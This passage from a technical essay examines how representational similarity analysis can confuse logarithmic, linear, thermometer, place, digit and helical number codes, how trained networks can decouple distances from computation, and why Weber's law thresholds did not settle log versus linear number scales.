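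Ties are a known problem in RSA. Nili and colleagues found that most rank correlations overrate models that predict many equal distances, and they recommend Kendall's τₐ, which gives such models no credit for their ties. Schütt and colleagues prefer a faster measure, ρₐ, which is the average Spearman correlation over all the random ways of breaking the ties. For m distances it equals

ρₐ = 12(x · y)/(m³ − m) − 3(m + 1)/(m − 1)

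where x and y list the two sets of ranks, with tied distances sharing their average rank. Here m is 6. For a perfect scalar logarithm, x · y is 88.5 and ρₐ is 0.857. Every positive exponent below 0.209 also scores 0.857, so ρₐ removes the apparent gap in the table between 1 and 0.93. A linear scale scores 0.714.

But ρₐ still favors the linear model when the true scale is n^0.1, giving it 0.94 and the logarithmic model 0.857. The linear model correctly predicts that the three one-decade steps get longer, while the logarithmic model makes no prediction about their order. The problem is that the chosen numbers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the logarithmic model predicts no order for four of the 15 comparisons between distances.

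Single neurons present a similar difficulty. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* reports recordings from 57 neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex, of which 31 fired steadily more or steadily less as the number of items in a display grew. For 28 of these, firing varied significantly with both the number and its logarithm. Among neurons whose firing increased, the average correlation was 0.86 with the number and 0.82 with its logarithm. Among those whose firing decreased, the average correlation was stronger with the logarithm (−0.82) than with the number (−0.73).

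### Changing the code

The thermometer code in the table has three units, which switch on between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and between 100 and 1000. So 1 is coded as 000, 10 as 100, 100 as 110 and 1000 as 111. The squared distance between two numbers is the count of units in which their codes differ. For the six pairs, the squared distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, exactly as in the logarithmic model. The ordinary distances are the square roots of these, and their Pearson correlation with the model is still 0.997.

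The three units in this code sum to log₁₀ *n*, although no single unit represents the logarithm. *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?* (Chen and Verguts, 2013) describes this kind of readout for summation codes, in which each neuron's response steadily rises or falls as the number increases, and the pooled activity gives the number. Such codes also arise in artificial networks that learn from unlabelled images of sets of objects, according to *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*.

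The same three units can be read on a linear scale. With weights of 9, 90 and 900 instead of 1, 1 and 1, the sum is 0, 9, 99 and 999, which is n − 1. A linear probe for the logarithm and a linear probe for the number itself would both succeed perfectly. So would a probe for any other quantity assigned to the four numbers, because a linear function can take any four values at four points that do not lie in one plane. The same happens when a layer has thousands of dimensions and the experiment has a few dozen numbers. This explains the perfect probe fit that Cacioli (2026) reports at every layer in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*.

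If the code is a true scalar logarithm, the best linear readout of *n* explains only 68% of the variance in *n* across the four numbers. Accurate decoding of log *n* is therefore stronger evidence for a scalar logarithm when a linear probe also fails to decode *n*.

The place code in the table has many units whose preferred numbers are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, and each unit's response follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one decade. On an ordinary number scale, units that prefer larger numbers are therefore more broadly tuned and spaced further apart. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) describes a similar arrangement in the monkey visual cortex, where the width of receptive fields outside the centre of gaze grows in proportion to their distance from it.

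If two numbers lie at t and s on the logarithmic scale, a unit that prefers c responds to them with exp(−(t − c)²/2) and exp(−(s − c)²/2). The product of the two responses is

exp(−(c − (t + s)/2)²) · exp(−Δ²/4)

where Δ is the difference between t and s in decades. Only the first factor depends on c, and its sum over many evenly spaced units is the same for every pair. The inner product is therefore proportional to exp(−Δ²/4), and the squared distance to 1 − exp(−Δ²/4). For one, two and three decades this is 0.22, 0.63 and 0.89. The distances increase with the ratio, so the Spearman correlation is 1, and the Pearson correlation is 0.98. Since all the vectors have the same length, 1 − exp(−Δ²/4) is also the cosine distance, for which the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

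This calculation assumes that units cover the scale from well below 1 to well above 1000. If units are sparser near the ends, numbers there activate fewer of them, and Kriegeskorte and Wei note that the two ends of the curve may move closer together. With only four units, preferring 1, 10, 100 and 1000, the step from 10 to 100 becomes 17% longer than the steps on either side. The Spearman and Pearson correlations are still high, at 0.95 and 0.96.

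Digit codes are more surprising because they can treat digits as arbitrary symbols. Suppose each position in a number (ones, tens, hundreds, thousands) has ten units, one per digit, and all ten are inactive when the number is too short to reach that position. Going from 1 to 10 activates a unit in the tens position and replaces one active unit with another in the ones position, so the squared distance is 3. The other one-decade steps also give 3, and each further decade fills one more position and adds 1. The squared distance therefore equals 2 plus the logarithmic distance. The unsquared distances have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with the logarithmic distances, although nothing in the code represents 9 as larger than 2. The match comes from the number of digits, which rises by one with each decade. Padding the numbers with zeros to 0001, 0010, 0100 and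 1000 would remove it, because any two of them would then differ in exactly two positions and all six distances would be equal.

These codes score so well because the distance in each of them depends only on the ratio and grows with it. For the four numbers, such a code has just three different distances, d₁, d₂ and d₃, for one, two and three decades. Their order always matches the model, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation depends only on q, the size of the second increase relative to the first:

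q = (d₃ − d₂)/(d₂ − d₁)

The correlation equals 1 when q is 1. It falls to 0.89 as q approaches 0, which happens in a place code with very narrow tuning, and to 0.8 as q grows without limit. A code of this kind therefore cannot give a correlation below 0.8, whatever its format. The square-root scale gives 0.67 even though it places the numbers on a straight line. A thermometer code with thresholds evenly spaced on the linear scale gives 0.51, the same as a straight line on that scale. For these numbers, the correlation is sensitive to the scale but barely depends on the format.

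A helix on the logarithmic scale is less predictable because turning around a circle can bring distant numbers back together. Let the helix have radius R and climb a height h with each turn. Two numbers that are v turns apart then have the squared distance

h²v² + 4R² sin²(πv)

The distance increases with the ratio as long as the derivative of this expression, 2h²v + 4πR² sin(2πv), is never negative. Rearranging gives the condition

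(h/2πR)² ≥ −sin(2πv)/(2πv)

for every v above zero. The right side is largest at about 0.715 of a turn, where it is 0.217. Taking the square root, the helix must climb at least 0.466 times the circumference of its circle in each turn. If the numbers cover less than half a turn, the sine is never negative and any helix satisfies the condition.

Suppose a helix completes one turn every two decades and its radius is 0.6 times its climb per decade. Its climb per turn is then 0.53 times its circumference, so the distance between points always increases with the number of decades separating them, and the Pearson correlation with the logarithmic model is 0.95. If the radius instead equals the climb per decade, the climb per turn is 0.32 times the circumference. Points one decade apart are then separated by a distance of 2.24 and points two decades apart by 2, and the Spearman correlation with the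 logarithmic model drops to 0.

With one turn per decade, however, all four numbers fall at the same point on the circle. The circle adds nothing to any of the six distances, whatever its size, so the helix gives exactly the same distances as the scalar logarithm. Even a direct test for a straight line would not detect the helix, because the four points lie on a line and the curve leaves that line between them.

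### Choosing numbers that separate the candidates

Researchers can test the scale by finding which number lies halfway between 1 and 1000. The halfway point is about 32 on the logarithmic scale, 57 for n^0.1, 166 for the cube root, 266 for the square root and 500.5 for the linear scale. Adding 40, 200 and 400 to the original four numbers would distinguish all five:

- 40 is closer to 1000 than to 1 only on the logarithmic scale.
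- 100 is closer to 1000 on the logarithmic and n^0.1 scales.
- 200 is closer to 1000 on those two and on the cube-root scale.
- 400 is closer to 1000 on every scale except the linear one.

Thermometer codes and place codes that cover the range evenly give the same results as a straight line on the same scale. A researcher should examine these four comparisons directly, because they would have little weight in a correlation over all 21 pairs of the seven numbers.

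The range matters because scales that differ greatly over a thousandfold range can be almost alike over a narrow one. For the numbers 1, k, k² and k³, the order of the distances changes at an exponent of b = log 1.618/log k, by the golden-ratio argument. With 1, 2, 4 and 8, this is 0.69, so the square root and the cube root put the six distances in the same order as n^0.1. Detecting an exponent of 0.1 from this order would require k above 123 and numbers up to nearly two million. Adding numbers near the halfway points is easier than extending the range that far.

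If a code places numbers along a straight line, the distance from 1 to 1000 equals the sum of its three steps whatever the exponent, so comparing the two tests the format. In the table, the linear steps of 1, 10 and 100 add up to 111, and those of the scalar logarithm add up to 3. The thermometer code also has three steps of 1, but its distance from 1 to 1000 is only 1.73. The same distance is 2.01 for the place code, 1.29 for the digit code and 2.07 for the slower helix. This comparison is separate from the halfway test, which concerns the scale.

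A place code can still be mistaken for a line if its tuning is broad compared with the range. If the tuning has a standard deviation of three decades instead of one, the distance from 1 to 1000 is 2.84 steps and the Pearson correlation is 0.9997. The distances level off visibly only if the range extends well beyond the tuning width.

Noise can produce the opposite error by making a line look bent. If noise adds 1 to every squared distance of a scalar logarithm, the distances for one, two and three decades become 1.41, 2.24 and 3.16. Three one-decade steps then add up to 4.24, more than the direct distance of 3.16. Cross-validated distances remove this bias but have greater variance, as *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) notes. Schütt and colleagues give the increase as a factor of m/(m − 1) for m repeated measurements, so the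 variance doubles with two repetitions but rises by a quarter with five.

The numbers tested should be spaced irregularly, so that no circle completes a whole number of turns between every pair. Adding 3 reveals the helix that turns once per decade. If the helix has a radius of 1 and climbs 1 per decade, the distance from 1 to 3 is 2.05, about twice the distance from 1 to 10 and slightly more than the distance from 1 to 100. With a scalar logarithm, the distance from 1 to 3 would be only 0.48.

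Using round numbers also makes a circular code on the ordinary number scale hard to detect. A circle with period 10 puts all multiples of 10, such as 10, 100 and 1000, at the same position. Cacioli used 26 numbers, and 16 of the 17 that are 10 or larger are multiples of 10. Adding numbers such as 13, 47 and 382 would spread the set around the circle.

Other additions can test for the thermometer and digit codes. If the thermometer code's three thresholds are at 3, 30 and 300, 1 and 2 have identical representations while 2 and 4 are a full step apart, even though both pairs have a ratio of 2. More thresholds would smooth out these jumps but would not remove the shortfall in the sum of steps. The digit code places 1 and 9 equally far from 10, but on a logarithmic scale 9 is less than a twentieth as far from 10 as 1 is. The digit code also places 20 and 90 equally far from 10. Pairs such as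 9 and 10, or 99 and 100, therefore separate the effect of magnitude from that of the number of digits.

### Noise ceilings and direct tests

A correlation of 0.95 with the logarithmic model may mean that the model is right and the data are noisy, or that the data are precise and the model is slightly wrong. The noise ceiling helps distinguish these cases. Schütt and colleagues estimate it from the RDMs of several subjects. No model can exceed the upper bound, which is the average correlation between those RDMs and the single RDM that fits them best. For the lower bound, they leave out one subject at a time, find the RDM that best fits the others, and correlate it with the left-out subject's RDM. The true model should fall between the two bounds.

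In a simulation by Nili and colleagues with 92 stimuli and 12 subjects, the true model reached the ceiling and fitted significantly better than every other candidate. For a language model, separate sets of prompts could replace the subjects. Averaging over many prompts can bring the ceiling close to 1, and a correlation of 0.95 would then show that the logarithmic model misses something systematic.

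A model that reaches the ceiling is not necessarily correct. If a thermometer code produced the distances in the four-number example and noise limited the true model to 0.95, the logarithmic model would score about 0.947. Rejecting it would take enough data to detect a difference of 0.003. Choosing another measure of fit can make such differences larger. Adding a constant to every distance changes the cosine similarity between two RDMs but not their Pearson correlation. For the digit code, whose shortest distance is long compared with the differences between its distances, cosine similarity is 0.95 and Pearson correlation is 0.999. Schütt and colleagues found that whitened versions of both measures, which account for the dependence between distances that share a stimulus, usually distinguished models better, although the best choice varied between brain areas.

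To compare two models directly, a researcher draws a random sample of the numbers with replacement, calculates both models' correlations for that sample, and records the difference. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference depends on which numbers are drawn. Some numbers appear more than once in a sample, and the distance between copies of the same number is zero under every model, so the researcher leaves these pairs out.

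Tests that ignore the choice of stimuli can produce many false positives. Schütt and colleagues simulated pairs of models that performed equally well on 1,000 stimuli, then compared them on small random subsets. Tests that accounted only for differences between subjects wrongly favored one model in up to 60% of cases, when the rate should have been 5%. Adding subjects made the problem worse, because it gave more precise measurements of differences that were due to the chance selection of stimuli. An experiment that compares logarithmic and linear models over thousands of prompts but only a few numbers runs the same risk. Resampling the stimuli kept the error rate below 5%, and its estimates of uncertainty were accurate with about 40 stimuli and too large with fewer.

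A direct test can only compare the models a researcher includes. If those are a linear and a logarithmic RDM, the logarithmic one will fit better whether the system uses a line, a thermometer code, a place code or the digit code described above. Testing the format also requires an RDM for each of those codes.

Some of these models have adjustable parameters, such as the exponent of a scale or the width of the tuning in a place code. For example, *Control over sampling boosts numerical evidence processing in human decisions from experience* describes an analysis of electrical brain activity (EEG) that rescaled the numbers 1 to 9 with a power function and built a separate model RDM for each exponent from 0.5 to 10. In *EEG-representational geometries and psychometric distortions in approximate numerical judgment*, Appelhoff, Hertwig and Spitzer (2022) tested whether task instructions changed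 the scale by shrinking or stretching the distances between extreme numbers. One task was to average a single stream of numbers, and the other was to compare two.

A model with an adjustable parameter has an advantage over a fixed one because it can fit noise. Schütt and colleagues therefore set the parameter using some of the stimuli and test the model on the others. This method needs at least six stimuli, three in each half, so the four-number example is too small for it.

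A system may also combine formats, for example with a scalar logarithm in some dimensions and a digit code in others. Squared Euclidean distances add across separate groups of dimensions, so Schütt and colleagues allow a model RDM to be a weighted sum of simpler ones, with non-negative weights. A researcher could use this to estimate how much each format contributes. The estimate would fail with 1, 10, 100 and 1000, because the digit code's squared distances equal the thermometer code's plus 2 for every pair. A thermometer code with an extra dimension for each number, all of the same size, would reproduce them exactly. The weights are unique only if, for the chosen numbers, no format's squared distances equal a weighted sum of the others'.

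## Trained networks whose distances and computations disagree

RSA can give misleading results for trained networks as well as for the ten codes constructed in the previous section. Researchers have found this in networks whose task or features they control. Networks that rely on different features can have nearly the same RDM, and networks that compute the same thing can have very different ones.

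### Similar distances from different features

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call the first error a mimic effect. In their simplest example, one system measures the similarity of points in a plane by the straight-line distance between them, and another by the angle between them at the origin. If the points form two clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are far apart by both measures, so the systems' tables of pairwise similarities correlate strongly. If the points instead form looser clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the centres are still 9.9 units apart, but the angle between them is zero instead of 76 degrees. The tables then correlate weakly, although neither system has changed.

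Trained networks can produce the same effect. Dujmović and colleagues trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as dogs and aeroplanes. They then altered one pixel in every image, at a position that depended only on the category, and trained other networks on the altered images. Unlike the original network, which did not use the altered pixel, these networks relied on it entirely. They classified altered images perfectly but were near chance without it.

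The RSA score depended on where the pixels were. In one condition, the researchers searched for ten positions whose pairwise distances correlated above 0.9 (Spearman) with the original network's distances between categories. A network trained with pixels in those positions matched the original network's RDM about as well as a second normally trained network did. Scores were much lower when the distances between positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the original distances. If the pixel networks had also learned the original network's features, all of them should have scored well.

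The researchers repeated the experiment with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' RDM as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs. In both experiments, however, the researchers had fitted the patches' positions to the target distances, and such an arrangement is unlikely to arise by accident.

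For a comparison with human IT cortex, they therefore used only the hierarchy of the six categories. They placed the pixels for animate things closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. This was enough to match the score of a normally trained network. Six categories form only 15 pairs, so much of the score depends on getting the broad groups right.

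Dujmović and colleagues call a feature a second-order confound if it varies with the category and its distances mirror those of the feature of interest. The length of a written number is a second-order confound for its logarithm, as the digit code shows.

A code can match a graded model without being graded. In *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space* (2024), Cox, Rogers and colleagues simulated codes for 100 familiar items, half of them animate. Their target table, based on lists of the items' properties, had three main components that accounted for 81.1%, 4.4% and 4.0% of its variance. A code that recorded only whether an item was animate correlated with the target at least as strongly as a code with all three components. In the binary code, all 12 informative units carried the same signal, so their noise averaged out, whereas the fuller code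 had only four units for each component.

The same problem arises with representations of numbers. Suppose a system only distinguishes small numbers from large ones, with 1 and 10 in one group and 100 and 1000 in the other. Its distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with those of the logarithmic model. A linear scale, which represents each number exactly, correlates less well with that model, at 0.51. If the system instead splits many numbers, evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, into two groups at the midpoint, its correlation with the model is 0.71.

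### The same computation with different distances

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two independent features of the same input. In one experiment, the input was a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks output both features perfectly for new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the two directions along which the activations varied most, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance.

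The gap in variance between easy and hard features arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in more ways. To detect that exactly one of X and Y is true, a network can compute "X or Y, but not both" or "X without Y, or Y without X", which involve different intermediate steps. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of its four inputs.

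The features with the most variance dominate Euclidean distances. Suppose three networks each compute an easy feature and a hard feature that are equally important to their outputs. Each network represents its two features in perpendicular directions, and the easy one accounts for 90% of the variance. If the first and second networks share only the hard feature, their squared distances over a large, balanced set of inputs have a correlation of 0.1²/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.01. If the first and third networks share only the easy feature, the correlation is 0.9²/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.99.

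Lampinen and colleagues also found that two trained networks that both computed odd-or-even sums could look less alike than each looked to a network that computed only easy features. Two networks may compute a hard feature through different intermediate steps, which would contribute to this pattern. Switching to cosine distance gave similar results. In the earlier study *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), results also changed little with Euclidean distance, Spearman correlation or centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares tables of centred inner products.

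In the four-neuron ring code of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, whose distances change when all the preferences turn together, the discrepancy comes from the symmetry of the inputs. A neuron that prefers the angle θ responds to a stimulus at angle x with max(0, cos(x − θ)). Let the preferred angles be φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°, with φ between 0° and 90°. The stimulus at 0° excites two neurons, with strengths cos φ and sin φ. The stimulus at 90° excites the first of these with strength sin φ and a different neuron with strength cos φ. The inner product of the two representations is therefore

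sin φ cos φ

which is 0 when φ is 0° and ½ when φ is 45°. Representations of opposite stimuli always have an inner product of 0.

A linear readout works equally well for every φ because subtracting the responses of two neurons with opposite preferences gives cos(x − θ) exactly, and two such differences determine the stimulus. All points on a circle are equivalent, so training should not favor one offset over another.

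When the number of neurons n is a multiple of 4 and each still covers half the circle, the inner products vary with φ over a range of (2/n) tan(π/n). This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for 16. With narrower tuning, this variation persists in larger populations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. In networks with 15 active neurons, an entry in the similarity table correlated with the size of the offset at 0.76, but the reproduction error correlated with the offset at only 0.03. The CKA similarity of two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew, with a correlation of −0.91.

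Helical codes for numbers also contain circles. If a few narrowly tuned units cover a circle of last digits, two models could represent those digits equally well but have different distances between the digits.

Changing the weights without changing the output can alter the distances far more. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error on a task. The network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get a hidden representation, then multiplies that by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. But if the columns of H are the hidden representations, the table of their inner products changes from HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH. The table stays the same if Q is a rotation or reflection, but generally changes if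 Q stretches the space.

For example, suppose a linear network receives *n* and log₁₀ *n* and has to output log₁₀ *n*. One hidden unit could carry the logarithm to the output while another carries *n* with an outgoing weight of zero. For 1, 10, 100 and 1000, the second unit dominates the distances, which have a Pearson correlation of 0.51 with the logarithmic model. Removing that unit raises the correlation to 1 without changing the output for any number.

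Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution. General solutions only have to fit the training data as well as possible, and least-squares solutions must also have the smallest overall map W₂W₁. Both allow almost any arrangement of the hidden representations, including one that the researchers shaped like an elephant. Minimum-weight solutions keep both weight matrices as small as possible, and minimum-representation solutions keep the hidden representations and W₂ as small as possible. For each of these two types, the training data determine a unique RDM. In the example above, both types would discard *n* and keep a scalar logarithm.

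The researchers then let the weights drift randomly among solutions of the same type. With least-squares solutions, RSA correlations fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Correlations between minimum-weight and minimum-representation solutions were stable, but they were imperfect even when the two networks computed the same function.

Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs favours a unique RDM, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. By contrast, when suitably scaled noise is added to the weights, the expected error grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where the columns of X are the inputs, so the networks most robust to this noise are the minimum-representation solutions. Training methods that favour small weights may therefore make RSA more informative.

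A nonlinear network's representations can also change without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until its representations of 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

### Recovering the geometry a task requires

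Better stimuli can reduce the mimic effect. Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on several datasets and choosing stimuli for which the candidate explanations make different predictions. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that researchers will also have to manipulate images to remove second-order confounds. This is difficult with photographs, because nobody can list all their features. Numbers are easier, since pairs such as 9 and 10 are close in magnitude but differ in length. Dujmović and colleagues also regard RSA as useful when the model RDM comes from an explicit hypothesis, as it does for the logarithmic model, instead of another complex system.

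In the networks that Lampinen and colleagues studied, the problem is how much variance each feature receives, so better stimuli would not help. One response is to discard variance that the task does not need. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, find the direction in each system that best separates two categories, such as cats and dogs. They project each image's representation onto that direction and correlate the two systems' projections within each category. By this measure, the correlation between two monkeys was about 0.57, while the average correlation between 43 image-recognition networks and the monkeys was 0.29. Networks that classified images more accurately resembled the monkeys less.

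This method ignores differences that don't affect the chosen distinction, but it requires the researcher to know the task and assumes that the system reads the categories linearly. Qian and colleagues also reduce each representation to the 25 directions with the most variance before looking for the best direction. They report that their results are robust to this step, but in a network like those of Lampinen and colleagues, it could remove a hard feature that the output depends on.

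A more ambitious response is to work out which parts of an RDM the task requires. *Parameter symmetries determine representational geometry in overparameterized nonlinear networks* shows that the known weight changes that preserve a network's function affect its representations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units. Replacing a unit with 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the original outgoing weight, leaves the network's output unchanged but multiplies the unit's contribution to every squared distance by 100.

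Yamins and Nayebi (2026) build on this result in *Contravariance Theory* by splitting the similarity table into a unique core that the task requires and a remainder that comes from duplication and similar changes. The remainder can dominate a raw comparison, so two networks that compute the same function may appear unrelated. Several standardising procedures can remove the remainder and recover the core.

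The theory is named for the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Yamins and Nayebi consider two networks whose activations are related by a linear map and a shift, both before and after a nonlinear step. In networks with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs, each unit has a bend at zero. A linear map cannot remove a bend that affects the next layer, so corresponding units in the two networks must have bends in the same places. If the task requires at least m bending units in a layer of width d, at least a fraction m/d of the first network's units have a counterpart in the second, up to scale. For networks without redundant units, another theorem extends the match backwards from the final layers to earlier ones, with rare exceptions.

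The ring code is consistent with the theorem. Locating a stimulus on a circle requires no bends, because a layer whose units always stayed above zero could do it. So m is 0 for this task, and the theorem does not guarantee any matching units. The elephant networks are also consistent with the theorem, because their hidden layers contain structure that the task does not need.

The main uncertainty is whether real networks meet the theory's conditions. Yamins and Nayebi argue that larger models would not keep improving if most of their added capacity were redundant. But they have not measured m for any large model. Measuring it would require experiments such as removing units or retraining with narrower layers. They also assume that training does not tend to produce the rare exceptions.

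Even if these conditions hold, the match between transformers, the networks behind most language models, may be only partial. Yamins and Nayebi find that units inside the feedforward blocks should match between networks, as should attention heads, which move information between words. The coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector to which every block adds its output, need not match. Researchers often use this vector as a language model's representation of a word or number.

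Recovering the core would remove duplicated and irrelevant variance, but the result would still be a similarity table, and so blind to rotation.

### From small networks to large models

Small networks are useful because the experimenter knows what they compute. A single counterexample refutes the rule that similar RDMs imply similar computations, or the reverse, but it does not show how often the rule fails in practice. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether confounds caused the high scores in existing studies.

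We also cannot assume that a large model will have the same biases. Lampinen and colleagues found that colour, the easiest feature to learn, took up the most variance in some image networks. In ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shape took up more variance, although these networks also learned colour first. When the images contained three objects and each answer had two options, colour and texture took up more variance than shape in ResNets. In small transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output usually took up more variance than later ones, as did features with more possible values. We cannot infer from these results whether magnitude, number of digits or something else will dominate the distances between numbers in a language model.

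Network size alone does not determine whether an encoding format can be inferred from distances, because training can reduce a ring code of many neurons to four effective ones. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that in standard pretrained image models, the similarity tables for rotated copies of an image varied with the angle of rotation. Unlike the autoencoder experiments, this did not show that the different representations were equally useful.

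Interventions can test large models directly, and in language models they also reveal layers where the geometry of number representations doesn't match how the model uses them. Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated the method on one of their small networks. They averaged the representations of inputs with a feature and of inputs without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of the difference between the two averages. Moving along the easy feature's direction changed the network's answer about that feature for every input and left its answers about the hard feature intact. Moving along the hard feature's direction had the corresponding effect unless the change was very large. The hard feature contributed less to the distances, and smaller changes were enough to reverse the answers about it because the representations of its two answers were closer together.

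## Why discrimination thresholds did not settle log against linear number scales

The claim that numbers have logarithmic representations comes from psychology. Psychologists could not observe an internal scale directly, so they inferred it from the smallest differences that people and animals can detect. But two accounts with different internal scales predicted almost the same measurements, and RSA has a similar problem.

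### From Weber's law to a logarithmic scale

In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that the smallest detectable change in a stimulus grows in proportion to the stimulus. Someone who can just tell 10 dots from 12 can just tell 100 from 120. The smallest detectable change at n is Δn = kn, where the constant k is the Weber fraction (0.2 in this example). The law combines two effects that *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) describes separately. Numbers become easier to tell apart as the difference between them grows, and harder as the numbers themselves grow.

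In 1860, Gustav Fechner published a scale of sensation derived from Weber's law. He assumed that every just-noticeable step adds the same amount to the sensation. A step at n has size kn, so sensation grows at a rate proportional to 1/n. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* shows that integrating this rate gives log n plus a constant. If k is 0.15, each step multiplies the number by 1.15, so going from 10 to 100 takes between 16 and 17 steps, and going from 100 to 1000 takes just as many.

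Weber's law alone does not imply a logarithmic scale, because thresholds do not measure how large each step feels. *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021) separates the law from "Fechner's postulate", the assumption that all just-noticeable differences are subjectively equal. If each step instead increases the sensation by a fixed percentage rather than a fixed amount, the same thresholds imply that sensation is proportional to n^b for some exponent b.

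This is the form of the power law that the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in place of Fechner's logarithmic law. Stevens reached it by asking people to rate the strength of a sensation directly, and argued that such ratings made discrimination measurements obsolete. According to *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* (2020), researchers who used Fechner's method of adding up thresholds had also been unable to predict how loud each of two different sounds would seem.

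Direct judgments are ambiguous too. In an experiment described in *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding* (2021), 78 adults marked the number of dots in a display on a number line. Their answers were heavily compressed at first but became more linear over nine trials. A logarithmic scale fitted the answers well, but so did a model with no adjustable parameters in which people are uncertain and shift their answers towards the average.

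### Two accounts of number sense

The main dispute about number was whether its internal scale is logarithmic or linear. Dehaene (2007), in *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*, writes the two accounts in the same notation. Each time someone sees n dots, the brain represents them by a position on an internal line. The position varies each time, following a normal distribution with mean q(n) and standard deviation w(n).

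- **Logarithmic line with constant noise.** Here q(n) = log n and w(n) = σ. Large numbers are hard to tell apart because they lie close together.
- **Linear line with proportional noise.** Here q(n) = n and w(n) = σn, a property called scalar variability. Large numbers are hard to tell apart because their positions are less precise.

Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux favoured the logarithmic line partly because it would need fewer neurons. With number detectors spaced evenly along a linear scale, most would respond to large numbers, which animals distinguish poorly anyway. Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman favoured the linear line because it makes arithmetic simple. Adding the positions of two numbers gives the position of their sum, whereas on a logarithmic line it gives the position of their product.

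The accounts predict the same thresholds because sensitivity depends on how fast the mean position changes relative to the noise:

sensitivity at n = q′(n)/w(n)

On the logarithmic line, the slope is 1/n and the noise is σ, so the sensitivity is 1/(σn). On the linear line, the slope is 1 and the noise is σn, so the sensitivity is again 1/(σn). The smallest detectable change is therefore proportional to σn in both cases, which is Weber's law.

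Any increasing scale q(n) gives these thresholds if its noise is σn · q′(n). For Stevens's power law, q(n) = n^b, this noise is bσn^b, a fixed fraction of the sensation. *An internal representation of contrast based on magnitude estimation compatible with discrimination* points out that infinitely many combinations of scale and noise are compatible with a single pattern of discrimination.

*A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) uses this freedom to reconcile Weber's law with Stevens's. It treats ratings as a measure of the mean internal response, and thresholds as a measure of that response's slope divided by the noise. A researcher with both measurements could then calculate the noise. The calculation assumes that people report the mean response faithfully, and the number-line experiment gives a reason to doubt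 that they do.

Comparisons between numbers that are far apart hardly help. Suppose someone has to choose the larger of two numbers whose ratio is r. Dehaene's formulas for the probability of a correct answer are equivalent to

- Φ(log r/(σ√2)) for the logarithmic line,
- Φ((r − 1)/(σ√(1 + r²))) for the linear line,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.17, close to the values fitted to human adults, the logarithmic account predicts 77.6% correct answers for a ratio of 1.2, and the linear account predicts 77.4%. For a ratio of 1.5, the predictions are 95.4% and 94.9%. Researchers fit σ separately for each account, which can make even these differences smaller.

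Brannon, Wusthoff and colleagues (2001), in *Numerical Subtraction in the Pigeon*, therefore used a subtraction task. Four pigeons pecked a middle key until it had produced T light flashes, then chose between two side keys. One always required S further flashes before it gave food, and the other required I − T. In the first condition, I was 8 and S was 4, so a bird that subtracted correctly would be indifferent between the keys when T was 4. A bird that subtracted positions on a logarithmic line would be indifferent when log I − log T = log S, or T = I/S = 2.

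The researchers then changed I and S to 12 and 6, and later to 6 and 3. The indifference point rose and fell in proportion to the numbers. If the birds had been subtracting logarithms, it would have stayed the same, because the ratio of I to S was still 2. The time the birds took to produce a given number of flashes did not affect their choices, so they were not timing instead of counting. Brannon and colleagues concluded that the pigeons' number scale was linear.

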